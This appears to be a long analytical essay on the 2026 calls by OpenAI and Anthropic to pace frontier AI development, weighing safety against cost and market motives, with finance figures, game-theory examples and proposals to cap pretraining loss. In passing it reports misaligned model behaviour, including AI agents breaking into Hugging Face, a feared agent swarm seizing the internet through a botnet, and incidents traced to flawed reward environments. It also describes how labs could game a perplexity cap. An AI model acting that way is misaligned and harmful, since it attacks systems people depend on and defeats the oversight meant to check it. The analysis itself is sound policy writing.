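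Altman told TIME that it was "a good time to slow down". Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development* gives his reason as research observations that showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning models that did not behave as their developers intended. In a longer TIME interview later that month, he also admitted that OpenAI had made mistakes with its products and had fallen behind where it wanted to be on pretraining, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). But he said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum".

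Anthropic did not follow immediately. It argued that its safeguards already prevented behaviour that might call for such a pause, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### The postponed listing

OpenAI confidentially filed for a US stock-market listing in June. In an interview published on 12 September, the day of Amodei's first pacing essay, Altman called a listing "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and said it would not happen until 2027. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) also reports that Altman would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop development. He alluded to a pact with other companies to slow down while safety research caught up. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that Altman agreed with Amodei that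 the industry should pace itself so that society could adapt.

Altman's reason for waiting is plausible. Shareholders expect growth every quarter, and a chief executive who might halt the main research programme would struggle to satisfy them. The CNBC reporter Deirdre Bosa made this argument when the news broke, saying that "we need to slow down" is a very difficult story for a public company to tell.

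OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait after a poor summer. Its revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter but fell behind Anthropic's for the first time, and its chief operating officer and chief revenue officer both left in August. A prospectus would have invited comparison between its losses and a competitor's recent operating profit, and safety is a more flattering reason for delay than weak results. It is impossible to tell from Altman's statement alone which reason mattered more.

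But OpenAI's delay in listing its shares fits poorly with the cost explanation. A listing could have raised tens of billions of dollars, and a company that could not pay for its next model would normally want that money soon. OpenAI could afford to postpone the listing only if it had enough cash or could raise more privately.

### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities early in 2026 and had no immediate need for more capital, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. It burned $3.7 billion of cash in the first quarter, much less than its operating loss of $9.3 billion, partly because the loss includes pay in shares, which uses no cash.

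Revenue then rose to $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that the adjusted operating loss grew more slowly, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI was losing $1.09 per dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50. These adjusted losses exclude share-based pay, which came to another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026).

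The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI's spending had accelerated sharply in the second half of the year, and that the company expected to burn another $40 billion in 2027. At the 2026 rate, the $73 billion in cash would shrink to about $32 billion by the end of December, not counting any new funding. OpenAI could pay its bills in the autumn of 2026, but it would have to raise more money or spend less to get through 2027.

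OpenAI's long-term commitments are far larger. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed OpenAI contracts for computing power, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. In an interview translated in 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), Altman called building AI compute one of the most expensive infrastructure projects in history.

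Doubts about whether OpenAI could pay its bills predate the calls for a slowdown. In November 2025, HSBC forecast that the company would be $207 billion short by 2030, as Fortune (2025) reported. That forecast is now out of date because OpenAI has since raised a great deal of money and signed many more contracts. In 2026, OpenAI itself projected that it would burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, according to the research firm Sacra.

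### What frontier training costs

Estimates of training cost often measure different things. The narrowest count only the final run that produces a released model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), by Ben Cottier and colleagues, most of them at the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of such runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. It projected that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. These figures are now dated, but they show how quickly costs were rising before the current boom.

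Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on inference. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments and unreleased models rather than to the final training runs of released models. A rule that delayed only final runs would therefore leave much of OpenAI's research spending unchanged.

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 cover more because they include salaries. The company spent $34 billion, including about $19 billion on research and development, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Serving paying customers cost $7.5 billion, and sales and marketing cost $5.7 billion, TechSpot reported.

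Early in 2026 OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training that year and about $65 billion in 2027. The Decoder put the planned training total through 2030 at nearly $440 billion. Sacra's figure for inference in 2026 is $14.1 billion, less than half the training budget. Together, training and inference come close to the $50 billion that ThePrint gives for the company's compute spending in 2026. OpenAI's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $22.4 billion, less than its planned training spending for the full year.

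Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, is more optimistic about the labs' finances in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He estimated that a megawatt of computing capacity, measured by the electricity the chips use, costs a lab around $10 million to $15 million, and that Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. A margin like this lets a lab pay for more of its research from sales and rely less on investors.

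He also said the labs were shifting compute from inference to research. A lab that wanted to avoid training costs would do the opposite. But he was too hopeful about OpenAI, which he thought might become profitable in the third quarter.

### Why a lab short of money would want everyone to slow

The financial site Wallstreetcn stated the cost explanation most clearly. 张's *三巨头支持“放缓”、OpenAI推迟IPO！社区热议*, a commentary on the September announcements, suggested that the labs were managing investors' expectations and giving themselves the option to cut capital spending later. It suggested that investors would accept "we are slowing down for safety" much more readily than "we can't afford this any more".

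Competition strengthens the argument. Customers move to newer models so quickly that labs spend much of their training money just to keep the customers they already have, and no lab can safely stop spending it unless its competitors do too.

Based on OpenAI's forecasts, halving its training budget would have saved $16 billion in 2026, about a third of the cash it expected to burn. In 2027 it would save around $32 billion, or four-fifths of the expected burn. These figures combine forecasts from different months and assume that OpenAI could avoid the spending, but they explain why a slowdown might look most attractive just before the 2027 bills arrived.

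In a hypothetical market worth 100 a year, two labs each earn 50 and spend 30% of that, or 15, on inference. If both race, each also spends 30 on training and keeps 5. If both slow down, each halves its training spending to 15, still earns 50, and keeps 20.

If only one lab slows down, half its customers switch to its rival's better model. Its revenue falls to 25 and its profit to 2.5. The rival takes in 75, spends 22.5 on inference and 30 on training, and makes a profit of 22.5. The table gives one lab's profit in each case.

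| | Rival races | Rival slows |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab races** | 5 | 22.5 |
| **Lab slows** | 2.5 | 20 |

Each lab earns more by racing, whatever its rival does, but both would earn four times as much if they both slowed down as they would if they both raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Martin described, with money as the only motive, so both labs would want a binding agreement.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that customers keep spending when models improve more slowly. If some lose interest, the joint slowdown is still more profitable than racing unless each lab loses more than 43% of its sales, which would take its revenue below about 29.

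The second is that customers are very profitable to serve. Suppose inference took 60% of revenue instead of 30%. If its rival raced, a lab would then lose 10 by racing too but only 5 by slowing down. The profit from the extra customers wouldn't cover the extra training costs, so the lab would do better to slow down even if its rival didn't. This holds whenever inference takes more than 40% of revenue.

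OpenAI is closer to this second case. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was 39% in the first quarter. Its decision to slow before its competitors is therefore weaker evidence against a financial motive than it would be for a lab with high margins. The example covers only one year, though, and a lab that lost half its customers would have trouble winning them back. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic both seemed anxious to look careful without slowing so much that customers left.

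The Conversation's commentary, whose headline raised the possibility of a "strategic retreat", argues in part that commercial rivals rarely hold back. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

### The cigarette advertising ban

Cigarette manufacturers are a well-known example in economics of an industry that may have profited from a restriction on itself. A US law took their advertisements off television and radio on 2 January 1971. Advertising had been costly for every company, but a company that stopped alone risked losing smokers to other brands. In 1969, when Congress was considering restrictions, the manufacturers offered to stop broadcast advertising together and asked for protection from antitrust law to do so. The AI companies made a similar request for an antitrust exemption in 2026.

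Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin's *Finessing the Political System* (1988) examined tobacco companies' share prices and concluded that the companies had benefited from the ban on TV cigarette advertising. Woodrow Eckard's *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (1991) found that the ban weakened competition. Market shares changed less afterwards, and profit margins rose. New brands probably suffered most, since they had lost the quickest way to become known.

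But the savings on advertising did not last. Shi Qi's *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry* (2013) reports that the industry's advertising spending fell at first, then passed its old level within a few years as companies learned to use other media. The effect of the advertising itself is also hard to isolate. Since 1967 broadcasters had been required to carry anti-smoking messages to balance cigarette advertisements, and most of those messages disappeared with the ban. The industry may have gained as much from their disappearance as from saving money.

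The case supports the logic of the cost explanation because it shows that competitors can want the government to stop an expensive form of competition between them. It also suggests that labs would spend some of their savings on whatever the rules still allowed. They might spend more on marketing, where OpenAI's spending had already risen fivefold in 2025, or on getting better results from models they had already trained.

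The comparison with cigarette advertising is weakest on what the spending buys. Advertising seems to have persuaded many smokers to switch brands. Training also takes customers from competitors, but it creates new products and brings in people who had no use for the old ones. A long slowdown could therefore reduce the AI industry's growth much more than the advertising ban reduced the tobacco industry's.

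### Whether pacing saves money

The form of pacing OpenAI adopted probably saved it very little money. On its forecast of $32 billion for the year, two weeks of training would cost about $1.2 billion. The pause could have saved that much only if OpenAI had stopped all training and stopped paying for the chips, and it did neither.

OpenAI wrote that the new safeguards had also brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitored, including inference during training. A lab looking for savings would have little reason to choose this kind of slowdown, but it might accept one as the first step towards a longer and cheaper pause. The on-hold run therefore matters more than the two weeks.

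A deeper slowdown would save more, but only if OpenAI could cancel its contracts. AIStockWire found no public document stating whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of its $730.4 billion in commitments. The rest, owed to CoreWeave and Cerebras, is partly cancellable. Anthropic's terms are clearer and stricter, since it generally cannot cancel $441.7 billion in commitments unless a supplier breaks the contract. If OpenAI's terms are similar, a slowdown would do little to reduce what it already owes.

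Labs could also use the chips to serve customers. In the invented example, the 15 that each lab saves on training would buy enough inference to bring in another 50 of revenue, if customers wanted it at the same price. This would be far more profitable than cancelling the contract. But OpenAI's lower margins would reduce the gain, and prices would fall if every lab moved its chips to customers at once.

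A lab could also rent out its spare capacity. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared disclosed prices and found that contracts of three to six months cost about $40 million per megawatt a year, while five-year contracts cost between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. A lab with a long contract could in principle sublet its chips for at least twice what it paid, if its supplier allowed that. It would have to act quickly, because around the end of November The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. An industry-wide slowdown would put more chips on the same market.

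For a lab that needs relief, slower growth in future spending is therefore a more realistic aim than a large cut in current spending.

### Spending plans since September

OpenAI's spending plans were growing quickly before it turned towards a slower pace. In February it told investors to expect a compute bill of around $600 billion, and by July its figure was $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). If OpenAI wanted to spend less, its plans should have begun to shrink after the turn.

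OpenAI showed no sign of cutting back in the autumn. In early November its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that it would go ahead with its data-centre expansion (Reuters, *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI agreed to take 457 megawatts of new capacity for six years from the cloud company TensorWave (Dina, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, 2026). Oracle, OpenAI's largest supplier by contract value, insisted that their contract was fully funded (Dina, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, 2026). The Information's figure for OpenAI's cash burn in 2026 was roughly 80% above forecast.

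OpenAI's new six-year contract is the best evidence against the cost explanation, because a company that called for a slowdown to save money would be unlikely to sign such a contract two months later. But the evidence concerns total compute, so OpenAI might still be holding down its training while buying capacity to serve customers, whose demand grew quickly in the third quarter. Separate figures for training and inference since September would help settle this, but OpenAI has not published them.

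Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, doubted that the labs would slow down at all. He told CNBC that investors should worry only if the companies were "genuine" and said they would not go public, use more compute or train more models. OpenAI had postponed its listing, but it kept buying compute and training models. Luria's argument counts against a financial motive as well as a sincere one, because a slowdown that doesn't reduce spending cannot relieve a shortage of money.

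### Investors and richer competitors

A lab that needs outside money also has to consider how investors will react to a slowdown. Bosa, quoted by 张, thought that the labs' valuations depended heavily on continued progress at the frontier, especially with open-weight models close behind. If so, slowing down could cost a lab more in lost funding than it saved on training. A company as dependent on investors as OpenAI should then be the least likely to suggest it.

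Investors did not react that way in the autumn. In early November, Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that OpenAI had raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Investors were evidently willing to fund a lab that had paused some of its training and talked about slowing further. They may have thought that pacing would make little difference to growth, or that a joint slowdown would raise profits. Strong third-quarter sales probably mattered more than either. The round doesn't show how investors would treat a lab that stopped improving its models for a year.

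OpenAI's fundraising weakens the idea that it had run out of ways to pay. The $11 billion would cover only about a quarter of one year's cash burn, so the company still needs to raise much more. But its valuation has just risen by almost half, so it can probably find the money, at least for a while.

The cost explanation is weakest for companies that don't need investors' money. Google can pay for training out of its profits from advertising and cloud computing. Like its competitors, it would save money in a joint slowdown, but it might gain more by letting the race continue until a poorer competitor gave up.

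In the invented example, a lab that drove its rival out of business would earn the whole 100. After paying 30 for inference and 30 for training, it would keep 40, twice its profit from a joint slowdown. If the rival lasted two years, the richer lab would give up 15 of profit each year, or 30 in total. It would then gain an extra 20 a year and recover the 30 in a year and a half. A rich company that cared only about money could therefore refuse the agreement that would suit OpenAI.

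Google may have other commercial reasons to agree. It can't be sure that OpenAI would fail, since investors keep funding it and Microsoft owns part of it. Google might also prefer a predictable profit to several more years of rising bills. But a slowdown would cut into its business of renting out computing power. Google needed financial relief much less than OpenAI did when it joined the September endorsements of a slower pace, so cost alone doesn't explain Google's support.

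## Amodei's September 2026 essay and the market catch-up explanation

A shortage of money explains Anthropic's behaviour even less well than OpenAI's. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's sales exceeded its bill for compute, yet on 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. Some skeptics instead suggested that the labs had built more capability than customers had learned to use, and wanted a slower pace so they would have time to sell it.

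### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. He thought a more skilled swarm of agents with the same tendencies could have done catastrophic damage. Within 6 to 12 months, he wrote, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also pointed to milder incidents at other labs, including his own, and wanted every lab to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

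Amodei also explained what the labs would do with the extra time. He thinks they had no good way to use it in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and studying their risks was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. If slowing down gave researchers even one or two more years before models became critically capable, he believes they could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

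Amodei's plan has three steps, which do not have to happen strictly in order. In the first, every frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of ongoing access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes station inside banks.

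In the second step, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles. In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and compliance is verifiable.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, without waiting for its competitors, and called on governments to require the same of them.

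Embedded evaluators let outsiders check whether a lab that has promised to slow down is doing so, though they don't slow the lab down themselves. Without them, outsiders depend on the lab's own reports. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out that line because she grades companies on whether their reports are complete, not just long.

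The commitment probably cost Anthropic little money, since a team of evaluators costs much less than a training run, and it may appeal to cautious business customers. But outsiders who can see what employees see could find something embarrassing, and Anthropic accepted that risk two months before it sold shares to the public. The risk is greater if the evaluators can publish their findings without the company's consent.

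Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or the American lead in AI. He was trying to win over competitors, who would be unlikely to join a plan that threatened their business, so the phrase need not be the admission of a commercial motive that a skeptic might see in it.

The claim also fits some labs better than others. The 2023 pause letter proposed a ceiling, and labs below it could catch up with the leader. A limit on the rate of progress, applied equally to everyone, tends to keep labs in their starting order. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), which objects to letting the industry police itself, noted that Anthropic was winning the race in September. The kind of slowdown Amodei proposed would therefore protect his company's lead.

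### Thompson's overhangs

Ben Thompson (2026) gave the fullest version of the market catch-up explanation in *Frontier Overhangs*, an article in his technology-strategy newsletter, Stratechery. He accepts that a concern about safety motivated Amodei, but argues that pacing would also reduce several business problems by slowing model improvement. He calls these problems overhangs because they have built up as models improved so rapidly.

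Thompson's concession is more valuable because he has little sympathy for Amodei's fears. He rejects the premise that people can foresee an AI catastrophe. A week earlier, he had called the pacing proposal "unrealistic" and thought it was mostly aimed at political control of AI.

Much of the capability overhang depends on the harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Thompson argues that when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, customers were impressed less by the model than by changes to its harness, Claude Code, which suddenly made it far more useful. If he is right, a lab can turn unused capability into sales by improving its software, without training a new model.

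The harness also affects who makes the profit. Thompson argued in the spring that agents work best when one company builds both the model and the harness, which would make Anthropic and OpenAI hard to replace. He has since wavered, after trying to build a harness himself and finding it very difficult but possible. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also told him that Microsoft's harness could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, as well as open-weight ones. If customers can swap models that easily, a lab has to keep winning on quality or price, and it would have good reason to want time to build products that customers would find harder to leave.

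Thompson returned to this after the November elections, in which voters in many places opposed new data centres. *2026.46* (Thompson and Sharp, 2026), a collection of that week's articles, includes his prediction that a slowdown would give labs "time to actually build products that secure their ownership of the end user".

The same article describes a second gap, between research spending and revenue. Thompson concluded from Anthropic's S-1 that the company earned very high margins on inference and that its massive compute costs came from research and development. Competition determines the size of that spending, and he expected it to exceed revenue before long if nothing restrained it. He thought public opposition to data centres might now restrain every lab at once, which would be "great for the frontier labs' financial outlook". This is close to the cost explanation, except that the lab's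 problem is that its costs are growing, not that it can't pay them today.

These motives are hard to separate from the safety explanation because faster progress strengthens both. If models began improving much more quickly in the summer of 2026, as Amodei says, they became harder to control and customers fell further behind in using them. A lab worried about either problem would have called for a slowdown at about the same time. The September date therefore fits Thompson's argument but doesn't favour it over Amodei's own account.

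Reed Albergotti's Semafor column, *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026), was blunter. It suggested that spending billions on a race for the biggest and most capable models "may not be the best sales pitch". Most customers want a job done and don't much care which lab has the top score, and an investor may prefer sales of an existing model to another enormous bill. But Anthropic's S-1 six weeks later contained no sign that the company had decided the race was bad for sales.

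### How much capability goes unused

Surveys from 2026 show that customers still had a lot of catching up to do. A quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, and use at work was rising only gradually. The share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Fewer than a third of those who used AI at work therefore did so every day, and almost half of all employees rarely or never used it.

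The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was also flat, at 37%, in McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*. This is probably the best evidence for the overhang, since models had improved a great deal in the meantime without raising that share. But the share doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it would have stayed flat even if companies already reporting gains had tripled them.

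Other figures suggest existing customers were using much more AI. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, describes a huge rise in the use of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and labs charge for. Growth in 2026 seems to have come largely from heavy users, with most businesses and workers yet to become customers.

Karpf mentions Anthropic's boast of a $30 trillion total addressable market, meaning all the revenue it could conceivably compete for. Anthropic's third-quarter sales, annualized, would be about 0.2% of that. But the $30 trillion figure is meant for investors, and it presumably includes work that no current model can do. Only work that existing models could do counts as overhang. Revenue from the rest depends on better models, so a slowdown would delay it.

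A business may ignore AI because nobody there has had time to learn it, because the models still make too many mistakes, or because it has no use for them. No survey separates these reasons. Slower AI development would give businesses more time to learn the tools, but it would also delay more reliable models.

### The accelerationist case

Some AI enthusiasts also thought that pacing could be good for business. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) argued that accelerationists, who want AI to develop and spread as quickly as possible, should support a slower frontier. He summed up the idea as "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", a play on a military saying that means people finish sooner if they don't rush.

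In a hypothetical example, a bank needs four months to test a model, get it approved and train its staff. If the lab releases a new model every three months, each one is out of date by the time the bank is ready to use it, and the managers may decide to wait until releases slow down. If the lab releases one every nine months, the bank can use each model for five months before the next appears.

The effect is weaker if the lab keeps its older models on sale, because the bank can keep using the one it tested. Businesses that pay by usage also lose little by starting early, since they can often move to the next model without buying anything new. Rao's argument therefore applies best to hospitals, banks and other organisations that must approve every change, and hardly at all to a programmer who tries a new model on the day it comes out.

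Fast progress can also create demand. Thompson dates the boom in AI agents to Opus 4.5, and thinks agents need so much computing power that the industry will use all the data centres it is building. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between February and May 2026, soon after that boom began. Many of the customers behind this growth came because AI could do something new, not because they were catching up with an old product. They might have come later if the labs had slowed down in 2025.

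### When keeping a model on sale pays

Whether a lab gains by keeping a model on sale longer depends on how the model's revenue changes after release. Suppose each model costs 20 to train, and a lab can either replace its model every three months or keep it for nine.

If customers adopt slowly, monthly revenue might be 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then stay at 10, with each new model starting again at 2. A model that lasts three months brings in revenue of 12, for a loss of 8, so three in a row lose 24. One model kept for nine months brings in 70, for a profit of 50.

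If customers arrive at once and then gradually leave as rivals catch up, a model's monthly revenue might be 10, 10, 8, 4 and 2, then 1 in each later month. A model replaced after three months earns 28, for a profit of 8, so three successive models make a profit of 24 over nine months. A single model kept for nine months earns 38, for a profit of 18.

| Revenue after release | Profit from replacing every three months | Profit from keeping for nine months |
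|---|---|---|
| Climbs as customers adopt | −24 | 50 |
| Decays as rivals catch up | 24 | 18 |

The market catch-up explanation is simplest when a model's revenue climbs over time. A lab in that position would want to slow down regardless of what its rivals did. The example exaggerates the loss from frequent replacement, though, because customers can apply some of what they learned with one model to the next. If revenue kept climbing through every change of model, three models would together earn the same 70 as one and cost 60. The profit of 10 would still be much less than the profit from keeping one model.

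A lab can release models too often, even with decaying revenue. Over a full year, it would earn no profit if it replaced its model every two months, 32 if it did so every three months, 36 every four months, and 30 every six months. It would earn 21 if it kept one model all year. A lab on a three-month schedule would gain slightly by moving to four months, but it could do that without its chief executive calling for an industry-wide slowdown.

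Coordination changes the result because the lab's revenue decays when rivals release new models. If rivals also kept selling their old models, the lab's revenue might stay at 10 a month. One model would then make a profit of 70 over nine months, almost three times what the lab makes by racing. Some customers might lose interest, but the joint slowdown would be more profitable than racing as long as revenue averaged more than about 4.9 a month.

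### Which pattern the labs face

Labs' revenue from a model seems to fall soon after its release. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the White House, argued in June 2026 that labs recover a significant fraction of a model's training cost in the first few months, before the model falls behind the frontier, competitors appear and margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window," he wrote (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ball was criticising the US government for restricting the release of new models.

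Anthropic's accounts support him. Most of its revenue comes from its newest models, though part of this reflects customers moving from one Anthropic model to the next. A better test is how a lab's revenue changes when its rivals have the stronger model. Rivals did for part of the third quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's revenue still rose by 45% that quarter. The company as a whole was far from declining, because new customers more than made up for individual models losing their appeal.

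Cheaper models further shorten the time labs have to profit from a new model. Martindale reported in September that mid-tier models delivered 90% of the capability of the best ones at one-sixth of the cost. Many customers will not pay six times as much for the last 10% unless their work depends on it. In the same month, Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, described AI companies as shifting from competing on quality to competing on cost. She thought the price war might hurt margins but was raising demand. Labs can therefore also cut prices to get customers to use existing capability, without any slowdown, though they would much rather sell it at the old price.

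Open-weight models limit that price. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, three days after its first frontier model, and the open model can run on two desktop computers. Such models "don't need to win market share to set the price", as Patience (2026) put it in *Patience on AI*, because a customer can threaten to switch to them when bargaining with a lab.

Ball's argument supports the market catch-up explanation only if the labs slow down together. He complained that a lab that has to hold back a finished model loses some of its most profitable months. But if every lab takes longer to build its next model, the current ones stay at the frontier longer and the labs have more time to profit from them. Anthropic's request in September for a joint limit on speed fits this commercial motive and the safety explanation equally well. The pretraining delay that Anthropic disclosed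 in November fits the commercial motive less well.

The gain would also shrink if some developers stayed outside the agreement. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* put Chinese labs about eight months behind the American leaders. If the American labs halved their pace and the Chinese labs kept theirs, the gap would close in 16 months, and prices would come under pressure well before that. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. A lab interested only in profit would probably prefer a shorter slowdown, unless it expected the Chinese labs to join or to struggle without new American models to learn from.

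### Customers who want the next model

Some customers did not want the time that pacing would give them. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges had worried some of their startup customers. When a startup builds its product on a lab's model, the product improves whenever the model does, and some founders start work on things that current models cannot quite do, expecting that the next ones will.

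Thompson and Sharp give another reason for startups to worry. Thompson expects a slowdown in capabilities to hurt them in two ways, because their own products would take longer to become compelling and the labs would have time to build competing ones. On that view, the labs would benefit partly at the startups' expense, and the startups' alarm is some evidence that Thompson has identified a real commercial benefit to the labs.

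Worried customers can still cost a lab money. If only Anthropic slowed down, a startup could move to OpenAI or Google, but if all the leading labs did, the startup would have to stay, switch to an open-weight model or give up on the product. Hornstein's report concerns only some startups. Anthropic's sales grew strongly in the quarter that included the September essay, but the essay came out less than three weeks before the quarter ended, so those sales can't show how customers would respond to a year-long slowdown.

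## The autumn 2026 proposals to cap training, and what the companies did meanwhile

In his September essay, Amodei asked for limits on the rate of AI progress but didn't say how to measure it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Labs would compare their models by how well they predict unseen text, then agree not to exceed common limits until people had better ways to understand and monitor AI. For example, a limit might hold until researchers had a better way to monitor a model than the current method of reading the reasoning it writes out as it works.

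Amodei's second essay followed on 30 November, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. These plans are specific enough that we can roughly estimate what each would cost a lab.

### How pretraining loss works

In pretraining, a model reads a large amount of text and learns to predict the next token. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that came next.

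An online tutorial, *understanding perplexity in language model evaluation*, works through an example in which a model gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. The average of these is −1.17, and dropping the minus sign gives the loss, 1.17. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, 3.2. On average, the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing at random among three tokens. A model that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

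OpenAI runs this test on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and that model. Small changes in loss can therefore go with very large changes in ability. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

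Some research supports choosing loss over size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models with the same pretraining loss performed about equally well on later tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training data.

### What a cap would forbid and leave free

If the labs set the limit at 0.70, no lab could pretrain a model that scored below 0.70 on the agreed text. Labs could still sell their existing models, build products around them and look for cheaper ways to reach 0.70. They could also keep improving their models with reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Pachocki wrote of limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so a final agreement might cover more than this.

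Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit. His main evidence came from OpenAI's older models. The table lists the losses OpenAI measured for those models and the scores that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports for them on Anthropic's internal capability index.

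| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

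If pretraining were capped, a lab could move its spending to reinforcement learning and keep improving its models. Kaplan thinks that might be more dangerous than leaving pretraining uncapped. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which its models practise tasks for rewards, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

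Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models built on pretrained models of equal perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading labs, which Ivanov is not sure of, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Labs that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else.

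A lab could also cheat. Kaplan argues that it could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model that never writes the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones or disagree about what counts as cheating.

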